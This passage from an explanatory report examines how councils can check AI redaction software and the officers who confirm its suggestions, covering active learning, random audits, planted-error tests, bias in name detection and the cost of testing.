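When officers confirm every suggestion, the council also gets a label for every suggestion, so it doesn't need active learning to choose which suggestions to label. Careful, independent readings of whole pages are scarce because they take minutes instead of seconds. If a council uses active learning at all, it should use it to choose which pages officers read this way.

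#### Where the two are combined

Auto-approval creates a shortage of labels because nobody labels the suggestions that take effect without review. The model then learns only from doubtful cases. If it makes a high-confidence error, such as treating a planning agent's office line as a private number, no officer will correct it.

Retraining can also increase auto-approval without anyone deciding to. Suppose a council auto-approves suggestions that score above 0.9, and 60% of them qualify. After retraining, the scores rise and 80% qualify. The threshold is the same, but officers now see only 20% of suggestions instead of 40%. A council that combines active learning with auto-approval should reconsider the threshold after every update, and check a random sample of the suggestions that newly qualify before auto-approving them.

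Howard's developers have promised that the system won't learn to approve its own suggestions, but this doesn't determine how officers spend their time. Natarajan and colleagues criticise active learning for assuming that people "prefer acting as efficient labeling machines". An officer who must take cases in the software's order and can't follow up her own suspicions has lost some control of her work, even though she confirms every redaction.

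### Errors that active learning doesn't find

#### Missed items

The signature on the barn form has no score, so uncertainty sampling can never select it. The software might select the form because the reference number scored 0.60, and an officer who then reads the whole page may see the signature. But this relies on another item on the form happening to have a low score. A form with three high-scoring phone numbers and a missed signature would stay at the bottom of the queue.

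The council can improve its chances of finding details the software missed by scoring pages as well as suggestions. A small local classifier could estimate the chance that a page contains a missed detail, using the details officers have added by hand and features such as scan quality. The council could also run two models and send an officer the pages on which the models disagree. IEEE describes the general method, query-by-committee, in which several models vote and people label the cases on which the models disagree.

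If each model misses 8% of signatures and their misses are independent, about 0.6% of signatures would be missed by both. Faint signatures are probably hard for both, though, so the real figure will be higher.

#### Confident mistakes

The software wrongly suggested removing the barn's address and gave the suggestion a score of 0.91. Uncertainty sampling ranks it well below the reference number for review, although removing the address does much more harm. Poor calibration makes this problem worse. If suggestions with scores near 0.97 are right only 60% of the time, they are among the most doubtful, but the entropy calculated from their scores is only 0.19 bits, so they are not sent to the officer.

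Random checks are the usual remedy, but they can miss small groups. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails, but only about one relevant spreadsheet and quite possibly none. A model trained on that sample could learn to classify spreadsheets as irrelevant. A council should therefore add some handwritten letters, bad scans and forms with the kinds of names that masking tools often miss to its random checks.

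#### Labels that follow the suggestion

An officer who sees a suggestion before she decides may lean towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this anchoring effect among crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous text with help from a language model, but left open whether specialists would resist it better. The effect should be smaller for most redactions, because planning officers have specialist knowledge and items such as phone numbers aren't ambiguous. It could be just as large when it's unclear whether a sentence is exempt advice.

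Biased labels cause two problems in active learning, because the council uses them both to judge the model and to train it. Suppose 10 of 100 suggestions are wrong and the officer accepts four of those. The log will show that the model is 94% accurate when it is really 90%, and the council will train the next model on four wrong answers marked as correct.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a way round this. Its annotators labelled what sentences reveal about the speaker, which is close to spotting personal details in a letter. They made their own judgment before seeing the model's answer. The model's answers included some things they had overlooked, such as the hint that the speaker is a vegetarian in the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

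For the same reason, a council should train its software on the marks officers make on clean pages rather than on their clicks on ticked boxes.

#### Past over-redaction

Abigail Kunkler warns that AI will copy US agencies' habit of redacting too much, and her warning also applies to active learning. If officers in one department have always blacked out consultants' names, new officers will see suggestions to do the same and accept them, which will make the habit look better supported each year.

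The software can also learn to treat a whole subject as sensitive. McDonald found that the words a classifier had linked to sensitivity in the government documents included "terrorist", which tended to describe the setting of a sensitive passage rather than the sensitive information itself. A classifier like this may flag harmless reports on terrorism. Giving extra weight to the words that reviewers redact could help the software learn faster, but it could also make it pick up this mistake faster, since one overcautious reviewer would affect the suggestions everyone else sees.

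Uncertainty sampling offers little protection, because the model will be confident about a redaction that officers have made hundreds of times. The council needs labels from people who have questioned the habit. It could relabel a sample of old redactions under its current written standard. It could also add decisions that requesters have contested, as Lauren Harper proposed for the State Department's tools.

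### Dividing 100 extra reviews

Suppose officers have finished 1,000 documents, and the council can afford a second, independent reading of 100 before publication. It has to decide how many to choose by uncertainty and how many at random. (All the numbers are invented.)

The software classes 200 of the documents as uncertain because they contain low scores or bad scans. Without the council knowing it, 36 of those still contain a leak, or 18%. So do 24 of the 800 confident documents, or 3%. The council draws the random documents first, from all 1,000, and then takes the rest from the uncertain ones that nobody has reread. If the second reader catches every leak, the average results are:

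| Uncertain / random | Leaks found | Chance that the random part includes a leak from the confident documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 18 | None |
| 80 / 20 | 15.6 | 39% |
| 50 / 50 | 12 | 71% |
| 0 / 100 | 6 | 92% |

If the council only wants to find leaks in this batch, it should use all 100 readings on uncertain documents. It would find three times as many leaks as by reading at random, but it would learn nothing about the other 800 documents, which contain 24 leaks.

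That ignorance does more harm when something changes. Suppose a new version of the application form moves the signature box, and the software starts missing signatures without any change in its scores. The confident documents now contain 80 leaks instead of 24. A council that reads only uncertain documents still finds 18 leaks, as before, and has no sign that anything is wrong. Reading 20 documents at random would give it about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 80, and reading 50 would raise that to about 99%.

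An even split between uncertain and random documents is a sensible start. In the first example it finds six fewer leaks than reading only uncertain documents, but one leak from the confident pile may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of forms. If several months of random readings find very few leaks among the confident documents, the council can move to 80 uncertain and 20 random. It should return to an even split whenever the model, the prompt or the form changes. A council that auto-approves suggestions should keep the even split, since nobody else is checking its confident cases.

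The council should record the two sets of results separately, because only the random half gives a fair estimate of the share of all documents that leak. With an even split, the second readers find leaks in 12 of the 100 documents they read, although only 6% of all documents leak. Fifty documents give a very rough estimate, so the council needs to combine the random halves of several batches.

Keeping the results apart also lets the council check whether active learning is working. In this example, the readers find leaks in nine of the 50 uncertain documents and three of the 50 random ones. If the two rates are about the same after a few hundred readings, the scores aren't helping to find leaks, and the council should choose all its extra reviews at random.

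## Measuring whether the arrangement is safe, and when to change it

Checking a random sample of documents after both the software and the officer have dealt with them shows how many still leak personal information. This is the result that matters to an applicant, who doesn't care whether the software or the officer missed her signature. Testing the two separately can't show it, because the officer may read less carefully when using the software.

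### What a 92% acceptance rate can hide

The 92% acceptance rate that Malmqvist and Barber report for Howard could come from a careful officer with a good tool or an inattentive officer with a worse one, as this invented example shows:

| Out of 1,000 suggestions | Careful officer, good tool | Inattentive officer, worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions, all accepted | 920 | 800 |
| Wrong suggestions she rejects | 80 | 80 |
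| Wrong suggestions she accepts | 0 | 120 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |

The acceptance rate also leaves out missed items altogether, because it counts only suggestions. A council needs other figures to tell the two officers apart:

- How many accepted suggestions are wrong. A colleague who rechecks 100 of them at random should find none wrong for the careful officer and about 13 for the inattentive one.
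- Whether the officer rejects more of the doubtful suggestions. If the scores are well calibrated, she should reject more at 0.6 than at 0.99. An officer who accepts 92% of both probably isn't looking.
- How many details she adds by hand. If the software's recall is 96%, an officer whose forms contain 1,000 protected details should add about 40. If she adds three, she is missing most of the rest.
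- How long she spends on pages without suggestions. One second isn't enough to read a page.

The council should break these figures down by type of detail. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who properly reviewed the candidates whom software had rated green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. His overall figures might not have revealed this. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement alone doesn't show poor review, because an officer with an excellent tool should agree with nearly everything.

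Counting the errors that staff report is a poor substitute for these checks. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports with names, race and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, the software they developed for this, which at least half of the state's prosecutors' offices use. They estimate that 3.3% of the 1,067 reports in their main test still contained one of those details after redaction, but the offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.698% of theirs.

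The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a prosecutor may ignore a leaked name that reveals nothing about race. The offices' figure also looks too low because its total appears to include 93,091 referrals from Los Angeles, for which Walia and colleagues give no count of misses. The published counts reproduce the figure with those referrals included, and give a rate of about 1.6% without them.

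The rates also vary widely between offices with the same software. Contra Costa reported misses in 678 of 17,933 referrals, or 3.8%, while San Luis Obispo reported two in 10,737. San Luis Obispo also recorded almost no other problems, so I suspect its prosecutors were less inclined to write them down.

### The random audit

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone reporting their own mistakes. It could work like this:

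1. Each month, the software draws documents at random from those that officers have confirmed but the council hasn't yet published. Officers don't know in advance which documents it will choose.
2. A second officer reads each original in full, without the software's suggestions or her colleague's marks, and marks what should go.
3. The software lists the differences. A detail that only the second officer marked may be a miss, and one that only her colleague blacked out may be an over-redaction.
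4. A third person settles each difference using the council's written standard. Without one, this step is just one person's opinion.
5. The council counts the documents with at least one miss, the missed details of each type and the needless redactions. It also records whether the software had suggested each missed detail.
6. Officers correct the documents before publication and look for the same fault elsewhere.

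The council should report misses and over-redactions separately, because officers can reduce misses by blacking out more than they should. It should also decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

#### How many documents to read

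Suppose the audit finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have been lucky. If a share p of all documents leak, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A council that wants to claim a leak rate under 0.5% therefore needs about 600 clean documents. If the audit finds leaks, it needs more:

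| Leaks found | Documents needed to claim under 2% | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | 240 | 475 | 950 |
| 2 | 315 | 630 | 1,260 |

The council has to fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding documents until the result looks good enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Even a good system will often fail the 600-document test. If 0.2% of documents leak, the sample has a 70% chance of containing at least one leak. Exposing a bad system takes far fewer documents. If 9% leak, a sample of 50 will contain at least one leak about 99% of the time. A council could therefore read 50 documents first and continue to 600 only if those contain no leaks.

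These figures hold only if the second officer notices every leak. If she notices 80% of them, 600 apparently clean documents support only a claim that the leak rate is under about 0.63%, and the council needs 750 to claim that it is under 0.5%.

The number of documents checked matters much more than the percentage. According to Stehle and colleagues, the State Department's analysis called for a random check of 2.5% of cables, which meant well over a thousand. Checking the same percentage of a council's 5,000 documents would cover 125, which at best supports a claim that the leak rate is under 2.4%.

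#### Why cases chosen by active learning can't be the sample

Documents chosen by uncertainty sampling can't double as the audit, because those with only high scores have no chance of selection.

The council can still read some kinds of document more often than others, as long as every document has a known chance of selection. In the bc2 test, a person checked 103 documents. Short documents had about a 3.8% chance of selection and long ones about 0.7%, and the researchers corrected for the difference.

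Suppose a council has 200 uncertain documents and 800 confident ones, and reads 50 of each at random. It finds leaks in nine of the uncertain documents and two of the confident ones. Each uncertain document it read represents four, and each confident one represents 16, so the estimate is 36 + 32 = 68 leaking documents in 1,000, or 6.8%. Dividing the 11 leaking documents by the 100 read would give 11%.

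### Planted errors

An audit takes a long time to show how well officers catch rare misses, because it finds so few of them. The council can find out sooner by planting known errors and counting how many the officers catch.

Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was about to introduce Threat Image Projection, which randomly adds fake images of items such as guns to what screeners see. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

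In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more fake items were also more likely to find real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. But hit rates were higher for fake items than for real ones, so the scores were better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would catch.

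The airport needed about 100 fake items per screener for a minimally reliable score. A score that has consequences for someone should meet a higher standard, which took an average of 214 items per screener. Few councils could plant that many errors for each officer, so councils should use the results to judge the whole arrangement, not to discipline individuals.

No public body appears to have published results from tests that plant redaction errors. The ICO toolkit lists a related option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

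On the barn form, the council could hide the software's correct suggestion to remove the phone number and see whether the officer finds the number herself. It could also plant a wrong suggestion, such as removing the barn's address. Tests with hidden suggestions probably overstate how often officers catch what the software misses, because the details it really misses may be harder to spot than the ones it found. The test should also include details like those that past audits found the software had missed.

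#### Reading the result

Suppose officers find 41 of 50 planted misses, or 82%. Another 50 would probably give a different figure, so the council needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.82, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is a range of about 69% to 90%.

Howard missed 8% of signatures in its tests. If officers catch 82% of those, 1.4% of signatures still reach the public, or about 70 on 5,000 signed forms. Given the range for the officers' catch rate, the number could be from about 40 to 120.

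Planting errors may also make officers more alert, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The catch rate during a test could therefore be higher than in an ordinary month. The airport planted fake items in nearly 3% of bags all the time, and a council could likewise keep planting errors at a low rate.

#### Keeping planted errors out of publication

Testing an officer by hiding a suggestion on a live form is dangerous because the form contains a real phone number. If the officer misses the number and the council publishes the form, the test has caused a leak.

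The safest approach is to use complete test applications, made from old forms with invented names, numbers and signatures. They go into the officers' normal queue, but under case numbers that the publishing system can't release. The council knows the right answer for every detail, so it can count needless redactions too. The drawback is that the test files take up officers' time.

A council that plants errors in live files needs stricter controls:

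1. The software plants the error only in a working copy and blocks publication of the file.
2. When the officer finishes, the software shows her the planted error, restores the correct suggestions and has her review the page again. Airports do something similar, because a screener who spots a fake item has to inspect the bag again without it.
3. A separate check confirms that the final file contains no planted text and that the officer has dealt with every hidden suggestion.
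4. The software lifts the block only if that check succeeds. If it fails or crashes, the file stays unpublished.

### Whose details the software misses

A tool with a low average error rate can still have a much higher error rate for some applicants. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested masking tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft by putting different names into 32 sentences from customer-service conversations. Google's tool missed 51% of first names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people, compared with 19% of similarly common names associated with white people. On names from New York birth records, it missed 56% of those associated with Black families and 29% of those associated with white families.

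The gap varied between tests. In a set of similarly common names, Google's tool missed about 18% of both Black-associated and white-associated names, although that set had only 20 Black-associated names. All three tools did much better on the full names of members of Congress than on first names alone.

Those tools are now old, but newer models still have trouble with unusual names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral, and put them in deliberately ambiguous sentences. GPT-5 found 97% of common American names but only 72% of the names in this set. The researchers grouped names by what they resembled, not by ethnicity, so their results don't give a rate for any ethnic group.

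An officer might not catch the names that a model gets wrong. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 204 untrained people, who recognised 97% of the common names but only 66% of a selection of ambiguous ones that models often got wrong.

A model's recall can also differ between varieties of the same language. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) tested seven models trained on American hospital records, and all seven had slightly lower recall on British English (93% to 97%) than on Australian or Canadian English.

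A random audit is a poor way to find these gaps. If one form in 20 has a name associated with a particular group, an audit of 600 forms includes about 30 such forms. Even if none of the 30 has a leak, the leak rate for that group could be nearly 10%.

A council can test the software directly by putting equally common names associated with different groups into copies of the same forms. At Howard's prices, 500 forms per group would cost about $23. If the software misses 15 of 500 English names and 30 of 500 South Asian ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though a difference between three and six misses out of 100 easily could be. The applicants are invented, so the council doesn't have to record anyone's ethnicity. It can also use some of the same names in planted errors to test the officers.

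According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review those decisions for bias every month. The stakes in redaction are usually lower, but a test that takes this little effort could also run monthly.

### What to retest after a change

Redaction software can suddenly get worse if the provider replaces the model, someone edits the prompt or the application form changes. A new policy may also change which details the software should remove.

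The council should therefore keep a set of documents with agreed answers and run every new version of the software on them before officers use it. The random audit supplies these documents with little extra work. If the policy changes, an officer has to update the answers before the next test. A new form needs new test documents.

With its original prompts, bc2 left a name, location or other targeted detail in 30.0% of reports. Those prompts did not cover things such as "W/F", police shorthand for a white female, and text in foreign languages. Better prompts reduced the figure to 6.7%. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure may be too low, because they used the same documents to find the faults and to measure the improvement. To avoid this problem, a council should use half its test documents to fix prompts and keep the other half only for measuring the results.

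Monthly audits alone can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the leak rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the council reads 50 random documents a month. Finding one leak is weak evidence of a rise, because even at the old rate the council would find at least one in about four months out of ten. If the council responds only to three or more leaks in a month, false alarms are rare, but it has only a 46% chance of detecting the rise in the first month and an 84% chance within three months.

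The way officers apply the standard can change, just as the software can. The State Department found this when its reviewers misread their guidance. Giving the whole team the same ten documents every few months would show whether they still apply the standard in the same way.

### When to check less, and when to check more

Metadata should be the first task to move from full confirmation to sampling, because the council can correct mistakes in it. The figures in this table are suggestions, and each council should set its own according to how serious an error would be.

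| Task | Evidence needed before officers stop checking every case | What they keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| Recording dates and scales with high scores | 100 random entries with no errors, so the error rate is probably under 3% | A random sample of entries |
| Removing phone numbers and email addresses with high scores | 150 random suggestions with no needless removals, so the error rate is probably under 2% | A random sample of removals, and every page for missed items |
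| Reading pages for missed items | 600 random documents on which the software alone missed nothing, and no large gaps between groups | A random sample of documents |

The last row requires evidence about the software alone. An audit of confirmed documents may find no leaks because the officers are catching everything, so a clean audit doesn't justify removing them. The council should instead compare the second officer's marks with the software's original suggestions. Howard's test results fall far short of passing.

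The council should also wait until the results have held up through at least one change of model. Afterwards, any of these signs should bring back full confirmation for the task:

- An audit finds more errors than the council agreed to tolerate.
- Officers find clearly fewer planted errors. A fall from 41 to 36 out of 50 could be chance, so the council should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.
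- The software misses one group's names much more often than another's.
- The supplier changes the model before the council has retested it.
- The council publishes something dangerous, such as the address of a person in hiding.

The ICO toolkit suggests having a fallback, such as returning to manual work, and agreeing how long it should last while developers fix the fault. Manual work is practical only if the council still has enough officers who can do it.

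A senior officer responsible for information risk should decide whether to reduce checking, with advice from the data protection officer and the people who do the redaction. Neither the supplier nor a manager who has promised savings should make that decision alone. The senior officer should set the tolerances before seeing any results. California's regulators told prosecutors to confirm accuracy on "a representative set of documents", but this leaves each office to decide what counts as accurate enough.

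Increasing the checks should be much easier. The team's manager should be able to do it the same day, without waiting for a meeting.

### What the tests cost

This testing could use up the time the software saves. The calculation below uses the 30 seconds saved per document in Howard's controlled test. It allows four minutes for each audited or planted document and five hours a year to settle disagreements.

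| Officer hours a year | 5,000 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the software | 42 | 417 |
| Random audit of 600 documents | 40 | 40 |
| Settling disagreements | 5 | 5 |
| 100 test documents with planted errors | 7 | 7 |
| Left over | −10 | 365 |

The objection holds for the smaller council, which would lose ten hours a year. For the larger council, testing takes only about an eighth of the time saved, because the sample size depends on the claim the council wants to make and very little on how many documents it handles.

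Small councils can share the testing. Howard's four pilot councils handle about 17,500 applications a year, and the software would save them 146 hours if each application had one document. A joint programme of the same size would take about a third of those hours. It would test the software well enough if the councils use the same version and similar forms, but each council would still need to test its own officers. A council could also settle for a weaker claim by reading 150 documents, which takes ten hours and, if they are all clean, supports a leak rate under 2%.

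A second model can do some of the reading. In the bc2 test, a more capable model searched every redacted report for missed details, and the researchers used the human checks to correct its mistakes. At Howard's prices, this would cost a council about $230 for 5,000 documents. But the second model may overlook the same details as the first, and in the test it also flagged harmless ones, such as a person's height. The 3.3% estimate is based on long documents, and a person checked only 25 of that length. Even if all 25 had contained no leaks, they could not on their own have ruled out a leak rate of 11%.

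An audit also protects people directly, because the second officer reads the documents before publication. If 5% of confirmed documents contain a leak and she notices 80% of these leaks, an audit of 600 documents stops 24 documents with leaks from reaching the public. A council without time for any of these tests can still use the software, but it has no evidence to justify letting officers stop reading the pages.
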